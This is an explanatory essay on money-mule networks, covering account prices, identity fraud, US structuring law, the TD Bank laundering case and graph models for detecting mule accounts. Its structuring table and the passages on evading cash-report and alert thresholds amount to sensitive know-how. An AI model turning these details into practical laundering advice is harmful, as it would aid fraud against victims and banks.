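Many people don't know that they should refuse to act as mules. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study for the British Home Office, cites a poll of 2,233 people in which only 37% recognised that it is illegal for someone to give an organisation access to her bank account for £5,000 plus commission. Prosecutors also charge few mules because it is hard to prove that the recruiter didn't fool them too, according to Krebs on Security.

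Keeping mules looks harder than finding them. Jeffreson and colleagues surveyed 99 people who had moved money for others and found that their involvement typically lasted less than a month. About 36% of the 251 activities they reported happened only once. Some mules left when they lost trust in the recruiter, and banks or police stopped others. When mules hesitated, recruiters coerced and threatened them. The sample was not representative. The nine mules the researchers interviewed in depth had all been unaware of what they were doing, so committed accomplices may well last longer.

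In some cases the recruiter stopped contacting the mule. This is odd if mules are scarce, and the researchers could not explain it. Perhaps a used account becomes so risky that the recruiter would rather find a new one.

A large network is hard to maintain because mules don't last long. If each mule lasted a month, a group that wanted 1,000 at any time would have to recruit 12,000 a year. It would have to approach even more people. *The involvement mechanisms of cybercrime* (2025) cites exploratory Dutch research in which up to 9% of young people had been approached by a recruiter and up to 1% had been mules. If it takes nine approaches to recruit one mule, the group would have to make 108,000 approaches a year.

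One recruiter can advertise jobs to many strangers online, but gaining people's trust is harder to do at scale. SecurityWeek's *Inside the The Mule Network* describes recruiters who run several operations at once in different countries, though it adds that unwitting mules are much harder to manage than accomplices. In the survey by Jeffreson and colleagues, 80% of the activities began with a request from someone the mule knew, online or offline. A recruiter who relies on acquaintances will eventually run out of them, and then has to win over strangers or bring in another recruiter.

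## What an extra account costs and how long it lasts

The account prices that police in two Indian cities reported in autumn 2026 were low, which suggests there was no shortage of willing mules.

According to Rediff's *Mumbai Police Busts Mule Account Racket For Cyber Fraud And Online Gaming* (2026), a man in Mumbai allegedly paid people he knew Rs 15,000 (about $160) each to open bank accounts. He told police that a contact in Goa had offered him Rs 25,000 to Rs 30,000 ($260 to $320) per account. The account holders therefore got at least half the price, and the recruiter kept the rest.

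Police in Indore said that a savings account sold for Rs 15,000 to Rs 20,000, according to Free Press Journal's *7 Held As Probe Exposes Trade In Mule, Rented Bank Accounts*. A current account, used by businesses, cost Rs 1 lakh to Rs 1.5 lakh ($1,050 to $1,580), or five to ten times as much. Buyers may be paying for the higher limits that banks such as Wells Fargo give businesses. The price difference is some evidence that limits matter to criminals, although large sums also look more normal in a business account.

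The Mumbai figures came from a suspect under questioning, who may have had reasons to play down his earnings. The police have no commercial interest in the figures. Two cases from the same autumn can't show whether the price is rising.

### Where the accounts come from

Criminals have several sources of accounts, and some depend on far more people than others.

| Source | Cost | Who has to cooperate | Weak point |
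|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived holder | A commission on the money | The holder, who believes the work is legitimate | The holder may become suspicious |
| Rented or sold account | Rs 25,000–30,000 in Mumbai | The holder and usually a recruiter | The holder's real name is on the account |
| Account opened with an insider | A bribe, plus the cost of finding identity papers | A bank employee | One employee can expose many accounts |
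| Stolen account | At most about 5% of the balance, an asking price from around 2010 | Nobody at the bank, and not the owner | The owner may notice |
| False or stolen identity | Personal data and documents | Few people | The bank or the real person may discover it |

Prices for stolen accounts are a poor guide to what a launderer would pay, because the buyers wanted the money already in the accounts, not to move other money through them.

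KELA, which sells fraud intelligence, argues that criminals who use stolen identities face fewer human errors, leaks and informants than those who recruit mules. That is plausible, since police can easily find a recruited account holder. The 122 people arrested in Indore in 2026 were all account holders. KELA also thinks older stolen accounts attract less suspicion because they have a history of ordinary payments.

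IANS's *Delhi Police bust Rs 70 crore mule account syndicate* (2026) reports that, in a July 2026 case in Delhi, police arrested six people, including a branch manager at Suryoday Small Finance Bank, and detained four others linked to IndusInd Bank. Police allege that recruiters used identity papers collected from vulnerable people to set up sham firms, and that bank staff then helped open several current accounts in the firms' names without proper identity checks. The branch manager allegedly took bribes, some paid straight into his own account.

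Police seized 248 account kits, each containing the cards, logins and papers needed to operate an account. The group allegedly sold such kits to fraudsters in India, Dubai and Britain. More than Rs 70 crore ($7.4 million) had passed through the accounts, an average of about Rs 28 lakh ($30,000) each. The authorities had frozen roughly Rs 56 lakh, less than 1% of the total.

The group is thought to have operated for three or four years. Police began investigating after a man complained that he had lost Rs 10,000 (about $105) to a fake job offer. They traced part of his money through several layers of accounts to one of the sham firms, and from there to a recruiter, whom they arrested on 8 July. Six days later they raided the place where the group kept its kits and arrested the alleged organiser. Insiders had made accounts easier to open, but the investigation of this one small theft led police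 to all 248 accounts. These are police allegations, not court findings.

### When extra identities are nearly free

Identity checks are one reason accounts cost anything. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by the Microsoft researcher John Douceur, examines what happens without them in peer-to-peer networks, where computers do work for one another with no central operator. These networks protect themselves against a faulty computer by giving the same job to several computers. The protection fails if one computer poses as all of them, which Douceur called a Sybil attack.

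A computer on such a network can't see who is behind a name. Without an authority to ask, it can directly confirm that two names belong to different computers only by setting a task that one computer could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time it takes to solve one. Douceur proved four limits on this kind of test:

- A computer with ten times the resources of the weakest computer allowed on the network can pass as ten.
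- If the network tests names one after another, a single computer can pass as any number, because it can reuse the same resources each time.
- If a newcomer needs v existing members to vouch for it, a group of v dishonest members can admit as many false names as it likes.
- If members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even the weakest computer can pass as several. With 100 honest members and five vouchers required, it can pass as 20.

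Tests of this kind work only if all computers have nearly equal resources, everyone runs the tests at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty computers. Douceur thought that large networks could not meet these conditions and would need a trusted authority to certify who is who.

The same reasoning applies to payment limits. If a new identity costs nothing and no trusted party vouches for it, a person can send ten times the limit by creating ten identities. The limit then restricts only people who are honest about who they are. If each identity costs $300, the limit works more like a fee, and someone with $30,000 to spend can buy 100 identities and send 100 times the limit.

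Banks have an authority to rely on, since governments issue identity documents. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice someone has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive, and the authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities. In Delhi, the people responsible for the checks were allegedly part of the scheme. Even a perfect check would not stop a correctly identified holder from renting out the account.

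PayPal offered new customers up to $10 to sign up, then found that bot farms, which automate online activity, had created many of the accounts. It closed 4.5 million accounts, Bloomberg reported in February 2022. To profit, the fraudsters must have expected to spend less than $10 per account.

The fraudsters may not have made much. At $10 each, the accounts could have earned at most $45 million, and a PayPal spokesperson said the company had prevented most of the fraudsters from collecting, according to American Banker's *PayPal's challenges go beyond bogus accounts*, though PayPal had an interest in playing down the loss. An account that can claim a $10 bonus may not be able to move thousands of dollars, so the case is better evidence that accounts are cheap to create than that they are useful for laundering.

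Cryptocurrency wallets come closer to Douceur's assumptions, because anyone can create one without an identity check. Some projects give new tokens to early users in "airdrops", up to a maximum per account. Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops*, explain that the maximum encourages people to open several accounts. They also found a way to look for these accounts, because those with the same owner tend to make similar transactions and receive tokens from the same place.

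People have built campaigns around such giveaways. *Airdrops* (2023) describes Gemstone, a nine-day campaign in July 2023 on the blockchain network ZKsync Era. Its organisers distributed over 99% of a worthless token to exploit the rules they expected for a future ZKsync giveaway.

The number of wallets a typical owner runs is less clear. *ZAPs* (2026) scanned 500 wallets and found 32 groups, covering 97 wallets, that might each have a single owner. More than half the groups were pairs, and the largest had eight wallets. Only nine groups passed a stricter check of where their money came from. The scan is weak evidence against large farms, though, because a sample of 500 could easily include just a few wallets from a farm of thousands.

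### Unemployment fraud during the pandemic

The largest test of weak identity checks came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when American states paid out about $888 billion in unemployment benefits. A claimant could receive benefits from only one state at a time, but for the first nine months of a new programme for the self-employed, applicants could certify their own eligibility. States were also processing 15 times the usual number of claims, according to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Why Unemployment Insurance Fraud Surged During the Pandemic* (2024).

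*The Employment and Training Administration (ETA) Needs to Ensure State Workforce Agencies* (Hantz, 2021), an alert from the Labor Department's inspector general, describes a claimant who used one Social Security number to apply for unemployment benefits in 40 states. Twenty-nine of them paid, for a total of $222,532. This resembles Douceur's result about members who don't coordinate their tests. States could compare claims through a shared database, but using it was optional, and by December 2020 only 32 of 54 state agencies used it even partly.

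Investigators found that $28.9 billion had been paid on 991,793 Social Security numbers that appeared in more than one state, or about $29,000 per number, according to The Washington Times (2022). Not all of the payments were fraudulent, because some people had used their own number in several states. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2025) reports on a test of 181 such claimants, who had received $1.6 million. States confirmed 25% of that money as fraudulent. The office reported a rate of 14% in a second audit, which covered claims from suspicious email addresses. Neither sample was random, and the auditors did not check whether the states had judged the claims correctly.

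*Unemployment Insurance*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, estimates that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. States had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments by May 2023. The Labor Department objected that GAO's method "likely overestimates the level of fraud" but did not dispute that fraud was rampant early in the pandemic, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023).

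Stolen identities let small groups take large sums. They appeared in 35 of the 45 cases that the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee reviewed. In the largest, eight people near Atlanta used patient records that a healthcare worker had sold to steal over $30 million, or nearly $4 million per person. By comparison, the Zeus thieves had needed a mule for every $20,000. Some groups still needed extra people. One used a single stolen identity in nine states and recruited helpers to collect the debit cards on which the states paid the benefits.

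This is strong evidence that a limit per person fails when nobody checks who the person is, but weaker evidence about bank accounts. The states paid new money to each successful applicant, whereas a launderer already has the money and needs an account that stays open long enough to move it.

### How long an account lasts

The fraud intelligence company CYBERA collects mule account details by having AI personas chat with scammers. Recorded Future's *The Money Mule Solution* reports that CYBERA found more than 16,000 mule accounts in 72 countries in the second half of 2025. Of the accounts that came up in several of these conversations, 28% were still active 30 days or more after CYBERA first identified them. One account came up 25 times between September and December.

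If an account faced the same risk of closure every day, a 28% chance of lasting 30 days would mean a daily risk of about 4% and an average life of 24 days. That is probably too long for mule accounts in general, because the 28% figure leaves out many of the shortest-lived accounts. An account that closed within a day had little chance of being seen twice. But CYBERA started counting when it first saw an account, and criminals may already have been using it for weeks by then.

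Recorded Future also sells CYBERA's data, and a list of mule accounts is worth more to a bank if the accounts stay open. Even on these figures, nearly three-quarters of the accounts were no longer active after a month, which fits the British survey in which people typically stopped moving money for others within a month.

### When an account pays for itself

An account is worth buying if

q × d × m > P,

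where q is the amount it moves in a day, d is the number of days the buyer can expect to use it, and P is its price. The margin, m, is the share of the money that the operator keeps after paying every cost except the account itself.

Police in Indore found about Rs 3.42 crore ($360,000) in suspicious transactions in one account within a month, or Rs 11.4 lakh a day over 30 days, according to Free Press Journal's *₹3.42 Crore Cyber Money Trail Cracked In Indore*. Police in the same city reported prices of up to Rs 1.5 lakh for a current account. At that top price, the operator would need a margin of only 0.44% on those transactions to break even.

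Most accounts probably carry much less. At the Delhi average of Rs 28 lakh, the same price would require a margin of 5.3%. The required margin may be higher still, because the Rs 70 crore total behind that average, like the Nagpur total, may count some money more than once. Victims' complaints linked to the accounts came to just over Rs 20 crore, or Rs 8 lakh per account. If that was all the stolen money, the operator would need a margin of 19%. A network like QQAAZZ, which charged up to 50%, could afford this, but one that charged 10% could not.

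The table shows how the break-even margin changes if accounts become more expensive or banks close them sooner.

| | Busy Indore account | Average Delhi account |
|---|---|---|
| Price of Rs 1.5 lakh | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| Price doubles | 0.9% | 11% |
| Account lasts a tenth as long | 4.4% | 53% |
| Both | 8.8% | 106% |

A margin above 100% is impossible, so the Delhi account in the last row would lose money no matter what the operator charged. The calculation assumes that the account moves the same amount each day. An operator who expects an early closure could move the money faster, unless a payment limit prevents it. With a limit of Rs 1 lakh a day, the Indore account could move only Rs 30 lakh in a month, and the break-even margin would rise to 5%. If the bank also closed the account after three days, the break-even margin would be 50%.

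Some accounts never work. If half the accounts an operator buys are useless, each working one costs twice the listed price. KELA found many complaints on criminal forums about laundering services that took the money and disappeared. Mules who steal the money also reduce the operator's profit.

Large buyers may also push up the price they pay for every account. If an operator can buy 1,000 accounts at Rs 1 lakh each but must pay Rs 1.5 lakh each for 2,000, the total cost rises from Rs 10 crore to Rs 30 crore, so each extra account effectively costs Rs 2 lakh. Moving $1 billion at the Delhi average per account would take about 34,000 accounts, 136 times the number police seized there. At Rs 1.5 lakh each, they would cost roughly $53 million, which a billion-dollar operation could afford. But nobody in these cases tried to buy anything like that many, so we can't tell from these prices what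 34,000 would cost. Higher prices might also persuade more people to sell their accounts.

In the model so far, losing one account has no effect on the others. *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms* (2026), which models people who farm digital rewards with many accounts, assumes instead that the farmer collects only if every account escapes detection. Florêncio and Herley made a similar assumption about a theft split into small transfers. Under the 2026 paper's assumption, each new account adds a possible reward but raises the chance that the farmer loses everything, so beyond some number, adding accounts reduces the expected profit.

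Suppose each account has a 1% chance of being caught and costs a tenth of what it would earn. With no further penalty for getting caught, the most profitable number of accounts is 78. Even if the accounts were free, the most profitable number would be only about 100.

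## Structuring law: limits that follow the person, not the account

Buying more accounts helps someone get around a limit only if the limit applies to each account separately. Under American law, a bank must add up the cash one person deposits in a day across all of that person's accounts and report large totals. Anyone who splits a sum to avoid that report commits a crime, even if the money was obtained legally.

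### The $10,000 rule and the 1986 offence

The rule on reporting cash above $10,000 comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. In the 1980s drug launderers got around it by splitting cash into bundles below the threshold. An organiser sent several people, known as smurfs after the cartoon characters, to deposit the bundles at different branches and banks. Federal appeals courts in several parts of the country did not regard splitting deposits this way as a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*.

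Congress made structuring a crime in October 1986. The statute, as published by FindLaw, covers anyone who structures a transaction with "one or more" financial institutions, or helps to, in order to evade the reporting requirement. The maximum sentence is five years, or ten if the person is also breaking another law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. Someone depositing $9,900 at a time would pass $100,000 with the eleventh deposit.

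The structuring offence works together with a rule on how banks count cash. A bank must add up all the cash that a person brings in during one business day, including cash that others bring in on that person's behalf, and do the same for withdrawals. It must also record who handed over the money and whose account it went into.

| How the person splits the cash | Must a bank file a cash report? | Is it structuring? |
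|---|---|---|
| $9,000 into each of five accounts at one bank on one day | Yes | Yes, as an attempt |
| $9,000 a day at one bank for five days | No | Yes |
| $9,000 at each of five banks on one day | No | Yes |
| Five helpers each deposit $9,000 at one bank on one day | Yes, if the bank knows whom they are acting for | Yes |

Splitting a sum across accounts at the same bank does not avoid the threshold, but splitting it across banks, days or helpers can. Congress therefore needed an offence based on purpose as well as a rule for adding transactions together.

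### What a depositor has to know

The original penalty applied to people who broke the law "willfully", and defendants argued that this protected anyone who did not know structuring was illegal. Almost all appeals courts disagreed, but in January 1994 a sharply divided Supreme Court sided with the defendants in *Ratzlaf v. United States*. Prosecutors then had to prove that a depositor knew both that the bank had a duty to report and that avoiding the report was illegal.

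According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the ruling forced prosecutors to drop many pending cases, because agents who had finished their investigations generally had no evidence of what the defendant knew about the law. People already convicted began to petition the courts. That September, Congress removed the requirement to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant knew banks report cash above $10,000 and meant to avoid the report, but ignorance of the structuring law is no longer a defence.

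Someone hired to make deposits who knows about the report and helps to avoid it can go to prison for that alone, whatever the source of the money. A recruit who has never heard of the report lacks the purpose the offence requires, but the organiser still has it. Keeping recruits ignorant therefore gives the organiser little legal protection, and an ignorant recruit has no reason to lie when a teller asks whose money it is.

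### Avoiding one report and causing another

FinCEN has published examples of depositors whose behavior revealed their structuring. *State Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring to Avoid BSA Reporting Requirements* describes a man who opened accounts at several banks in one county within two and a half weeks. He deposited more than $540,000 in $100 bills, in amounts between $9,000 and $9,900, which would have required at least 55 deposits.

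He used several banks, but when the state attorney general's office began to investigate, it found that other banks had filed suspicious activity reports on him over the same period. He told the court that he knew nothing about reporting rules. But he had once told a teller who was preparing a cash report that he thought banks only filed such reports for amounts over $10,000. After the teller replied that the bank filed them for $10,000 or more, he began making deposits below that figure. A jury convicted him on nearly 60 felony charges.

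FinCEN's *Judge Rules Defendant Guilty of Structuring; No Connection to Criminal Activity Alleged* describes a limousine business owner who deposited about $140,000 in roughly 15 visits over five months in 2007. On one visit he handed a teller two stacks of $10,000, one for his own account and one for his firm's. When the teller began to prepare a cash report, he took $100 off each stack. The remaining $19,800 was still above the reporting threshold, because one person's cash deposits in a day are added together whichever accounts they go into. He ended up depositing only $9,900. A federal judge found him guilty over that deposit and acquitted him on a second count. Prosecutors never alleged that the money came from crime.

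Both men tried to avoid a routine cash report and gave the bank grounds to file a more damaging suspicious activity report. Anthony, who argued for a higher threshold in a Cato Institute letter to regulators, says the vast majority of Bank Secrecy Act reports exist only because somebody crossed the $10,000 threshold. A cash report therefore reveals little about the customer. The bank singles a customer out when it files a suspicious activity report, and the minimum for that report is $5,000, half the cash threshold.

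These examples can't show how often splitting fails, because FinCEN chose them from successful prosecutions. Both men had made large deposits just below the threshold and discussed or handled the cash report in front of a teller. A careful ring with many depositors would give each bank much less to notice, and would not appear among FinCEN's examples if it was never caught.

### TD Bank

The group that moved more than $470 million through TD Bank at first looks like that careful ring. Its leader, Da Ying Sze, owned a garment company in Queens. He laundered $653 million in drug money and other criminal cash between 2016 and 2021, according to the IRS's *Queens man admits orchestrating $653 million money laundering conspiracy* (2022). At TD he used accounts in the names of shell companies and other people, and quickly moved the money out by wire or official bank cheque. He charged 1% to 2%,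 while QQAAZZ charged cybercriminals up to 50% for a different service, moving stolen bank transfers.

But Sze made large deposits. On 21 July 2020 he carried out a $372,000 cash transaction at a branch in midtown Manhattan while the account holder sat in the background, and another for $290,000 at a different branch. These details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), the charges to which TD's American parent company pleaded guilty.

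TD filed 564 reports covering $412.9 million of the network's cash transactions, but the reports did not name Sze as the person making the transactions. They averaged $732,000 each, 73 times the $10,000 reporting threshold, and their total equals 87% of what the network moved through the bank.

The parallel accounts hid Sze's name but not the size of his deposits. The cash report has a field for the person who physically made the transaction, which allows investigators to connect deposits in different accounts. A rule that counts by person can't work if the bank leaves this name out. TD's forms came with the account holder's details already filled in, and employees regularly added no one else. Only 20 reports contained any sign of Sze.

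Some employees had a reason to leave Sze's name out of cash reports, because Sze gave branch staff more than $57,000 in gift cards. Wilfredo Aquino, an assistant branch manager, accepted over $11,000 in cards and processed about 1,680 official cheques worth $92 million for the network, according to *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced for Facilitating Money Laundering, Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey. He never named Sze in a cash report, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison in July 2026.

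Other employees tried to raise the alarm. When one asked in February 2021 how Sze's transactions were not money laundering, a colleague answered, "oh it 100% is". A branch manager told his superiors that tellers no longer felt comfortable handling them. But the team that received internal warnings was understaffed and told several branches they need not send more about customers it already knew of, including Sze's network. The bank eventually filed suspicious activity reports on the network, but they left out Sze and covered about 70% of the suspicious activity.

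TD's automated monitoring was no better. Managers kept the compliance budget flat, added no new alert rules between 2014 and late 2022, and removed at least nine. From January 2018 to April 2024 the system did not monitor 92% of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion. In 2011 the bank switched off its alerts for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them, but left them off for 11 years. Those alerts would have flagged Sze's business accounts 271 times.

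A second network, which posed as a jewellery business, barely split its cash. It put more than $122 million into a single account without triggering any automated alerts. The bank knew the account was connected to the network's other companies because the same people had signed for all of them.

Splitting mattered more in a scheme that withdrew money from cash machines in Colombia. Five TD employees took bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account to open and maintain accounts for launderers. Those accounts moved about $39 million in 194,940 withdrawals, about $200 at a time. One network had about 30 accounts and as many as 46 debit cards for a single account, although the bank's policy allowed 15. It withdrew 40 to 50 times the daily limit for a personal account. The launderers clearly got around a payment limit with many small transactions, but they did so largely by collecting cards, and they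 needed help from inside the bank.

Withdrawals in Colombia from all TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. The 2021 withdrawals came from 12,227 accounts and averaged about $12,400 per account, close to the Indore average. Some of those customers may have been ordinary travellers, and the total does not show how many groups were involved.

The bank's neglect explains the size of the Sze case much better than splitting does. To move $474 million in deposits of $10,000, Sze would have needed 47,400 deposits, about 60 every working day for three years. At the rates he charged, he would have earned $100 to $200 on each and had to pay the depositor out of that. Instead, he found a bank that accepted the money in large sums. He told investigators that he had tried many banks and that TD's policies were by far the most permissive.

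Stricter banks did not stop him entirely, though. About $179 million of his $653 million went through other banks, some of it before he began using TD in 2018. The network with 30 accounts also took about 30% of its Colombian money from other banks, even though TD's managers believed competitors' safeguards were driving such customers away.

Bloomberg Law's *The Criminal Money Laundering Scams That Cost TD Bank Billions* (2025) reports that federal agents had been watching Sze for months by the spring of 2021. His case prompted the investigation of TD, according to Banking Dive. In October 2024, the bank agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion to settle with the Justice Department, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). FinCEN separately fined the bank $1.3 billion and found that it had failed to report about $1.5 billion in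 suspicious transactions.

### Seizures of lawful money

A few years before Sze brought his cash to TD, the IRS was seizing much smaller sums from shopkeepers. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) examined a random sample of investigations from 2012 to 2014 in which agents had seized assets mainly for structuring. The auditors could determine the source of the money in 278 cases, and in 252 of those (91%) they found no evidence of an illegal source or any other illegal activity.

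Most of the 252 cases involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. The IRS established tax violations in 21. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, about $74,000 per case.

Agents usually seized the money because of the transaction pattern and interviewed the owner afterwards. In 54 cases the owner offered a realistic explanation or defence, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that the agents had considered it. Some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures that ended in a negotiated settlement. Only one of the 252 owners took the case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a deadline.

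The audit weakens both sides of the argument about splitting. Investigators could evidently find people who split cash, even when each deposit was below the threshold. But only 47 of the 278 cases, about one in six, involved anything illegal beyond the structuring itself, even counting tax violations. If that is typical, a launderer's deposits are hidden among those of many people whose only offense is structuring. The true share of cases involving another offense may be higher, because the auditors thought many of the patterns could indicate tax avoidance that the IRS had not established.

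In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring except in unusual circumstances. Investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 in the 2014 fiscal year to 22 in the next. Members of Congress from both parties also wanted a law and reintroduced the RESPECT Act days after the audit (Money Laundering News, 2017). Congress adopted the reform in 2019 as part of the Taxpayer First Act. The IRS may now seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner was trying to conceal another crime.

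In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators said that deposits at or near $10,000 are not by themselves enough to require a suspicious activity report. The bank also needs some reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the cash report. A customer who takes $100 off a stack of cash in front of a teller would still give the bank a reason, but a series of $9,500 deposits from a busy restaurant might not. The guidance did not change the law, but it makes it less certain that a bank will file a suspicious activity report on someone who avoids a cash report.

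Convictions for structuring are rare, so a criminal who splits cash has little reason to fear this offence alone. TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a page of court statistics from Syracuse University, lists only four for the 2026 fiscal year, though the count may not cover the whole year. Prosecutors can charge a launderer with more serious crimes instead, as they did with Sze.

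### Where the threshold stands

The threshold was still $10,000 in autumn 2026, but would have been roughly $80,000 if it had kept up with inflation since the early 1970s. In June 2026, House Republicans asked FinCEN to raise reporting thresholds, citing an estimate that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act costs the financial sector $59 billion a year (Orrick, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was working on increases that might depend on how long a bank had known the customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

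FinCEN has moved in the opposite direction near the Mexican border. It requires certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026). An earlier border order set the threshold at $200, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*.

The lower the threshold, the more work splitting takes. The man who deposited $540,000 needed at least 55 deposits to stay below $10,000. He would have needed only seven if the threshold were $80,000, but more than 540 if it were $1,000. A lower threshold also produces many more reports on innocent people, which investigators have to sort through to find the launderers.

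### What carries over to electronic payments

The cash rule does not cover electronic payments. A customer who sends $50,000 by bank transfer triggers no cash report, so splitting the transfer would not evade one. Splitting a payment to stay within a bank's own daily limit is not structuring either, because that limit is not a reporting rule. If the money is stolen, prosecutors have to rely on the laws against fraud and money laundering.

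For transfers of $3,000 or more, banks must keep certain records and pass identifying details along with the payment, but they do not report to the government when a customer crosses this threshold. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve had proposed lowering it to $250 for some cross-border transfers, but they abandoned the plan in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*. The structuring offence also covers attempts to evade some record-keeping rules, so it may apply to someone who breaks up transfers to stay below $3,000.

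The duty to report suspicious activity applies to electronic payments as much as to cash, but a bank must monitor them to find anything to report. TD began offering Zelle in 2017 and did not monitor it until 2020. It then added Zelle to two alert rules designed for wire transfers, which flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Personal Zelle activity was capped at $10,000 in 30 days, so almost nobody could set off an alert. A network could have spread its payments across many accounts, keeping each one within both the payment limit and the alert thresholds.

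A bank can still apply electronic payment limits per person, as U.S. Bank does with Zelle, but a customer can get around them by using several banks. The structuring offence makes it a crime to exploit this gap with cash, but no equivalent offence covers evading a bank's daily limit.

Electronic transfers have one advantage over cash, because a teller can't leave the sender's account off the record. But the account may be in a mule's name, and someone else may be using the login. Sze had to appear at the counter in person, whereas a bank has to infer who controls an online account from the devices, payees and timing it shares with other accounts.

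## How a bank finds linked accounts

If a bank can tell which accounts one person controls, it can close all of them when it catches one. A large network would then be at a disadvantage, because it has more accounts that could expose the rest. But many banks still look for mules one payment or one customer at a time, so a network of hundreds of accounts looks to them like hundreds of unrelated customers.

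### Why simple rules miss mules

A common rule flags a customer who makes more than a certain number of payments to new payees within a certain number of days. Careful mules can stay below a high payment limit, but lowering it means the bank's investigators have to check many innocent people. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe this problem at OCBC, the Singaporean bank where they work. They add that each rule usually tests one feature of an account on its own. A mule's account may be fairly new, fairly busy and fairly quick to pass money on without being extreme enough in any one respect to trigger a rule.

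Rules can also miss a sum that a sender splits among several people. *GARG-AML Against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) explains that banks often add up the payments between two parties but not the payments one sender makes to several recipients. A customer who sends $4,000 to each of ten mules may therefore escape a rule that would catch a single payment of $40,000.

Rules catch some mules. Walusimbi and Ssentongo (2026), in *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking*, compared a set of rules with a system that also used each account's history and its links to other accounts. They scored both from 0 to 1 on simulated payments, with missed crimes and false alarms lowering the score. The rules scored 0.41 on mule activity, almost as high as the fuller system's 0.43. The gap was wider for structuring (0.26 against 0.57), and both did badly on layering (0.04 against 0.13).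 Real mules may be harder to spot than the simulated ones, which took in money from several strangers and sent it out quickly.

Johannessen and Jullum (2023) argued in *Finding Money Launderers Using Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* that a detector should consider links between customers, because launderers often work together.

### How a graph model scores an account

Ahmad and Deodhar tested this approach on real Indian bank records in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*. An arm of India's central bank released the records, which run from July 2020 to July 2025. Of the 94,063 usable labelled accounts, 2,488 (2.6%) belonged to confirmed mules.

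The model treats the bank's database as a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. Each account, payment, customer, payee, branch, address and postcode is a point, and a line joins any two records that refer to each other. Two accounts with the same address are two steps apart, because the path runs from one account to the address and then to the other account. Two accounts that have paid the same payee are four steps apart, because each account connects to the payee through a payment.

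The model turns each point into a list of 128 numbers that summarise what the bank recorded about it, such as the amount and type of a payment. Payees, addresses and postcodes carry no details of their own and serve only to connect accounts. The model then combines each point's numbers with those of its neighbours, and does this three times:

1. After the first round, an account's numbers reflect its own payments.
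2. After the second, they also reflect its payees and any other accounts at its address.
3. After the third, they reflect the payments of those other accounts, and other people's payments to the same payees.

A final calculation turns the account's numbers into a probability that the account belongs to a mule, and the bank gets an alert if the probability exceeds a threshold.

The model represents timing by the age of each payment in days. An account that is quiet for months, receives a burst of money, sends out a matching burst and goes quiet again may have the same yearly total as an ordinary account, but it can be told apart by the dates of its payments.

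### Results on the Indian accounts

Ahmad and Deodhar compared their model with a second graph model, RelGNN, and with three tree models, which classify accounts through long series of yes-or-no questions. The tree models received 58 summary figures for each account, such as the number of payments and of different payees, but not its links to other accounts. The researchers held back 14,110 accounts, including 373 mules, for the test, and set each model's threshold on separate data.

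| Model | Mules found (of 373) | False alarms | Mules in first 100 alerts | Mules in first 500 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main graph model | 337 | 68 | 92 | 340 |
| RelGNN (graph) | 295 | 76 | 96 | 338 |
| XGBoost (tree) | 236 | 88 | 99 | 281 |
| LightGBM (tree) | 222 | 58 | 98 | 282 |
| CatBoost (tree) | 229 | 98 | 96 | 281 |

The main graph model found 90% of the mules (its recall), and 83% of its alerts were right (its precision). LightGBM, the best tree model on a measure that balances recall and precision, found 115 fewer mules.

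About half of that gap arose because the graph model's threshold produced more alerts, 405 against 280. When each model raises 500 alerts, the gap shrinks to 58 mules. The tree models did better than the main graph model in the first hundred alerts, so a bank that can check only a hundred accounts might as well use the simpler tree models.

Ahmad and Deodhar think the remaining gap most likely comes from shared identifiers and the order of payments. They did not test this by removing only the links. But when they let the model use more records at the second and third steps, its ranking improved by almost as much as its lead over the trees. This is the study's best evidence that the records around an account help to identify a mule.

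The way the researchers cut off each account's history may have made the task easier. They ended a mule account's history the day before the bank flagged it, so that the model could not learn from the results of the investigation. Ordinary accounts had no flag date, so the researchers ended their histories the day before the last payment. The model may have learned to distinguish these two cut-offs in addition to recognising mules.

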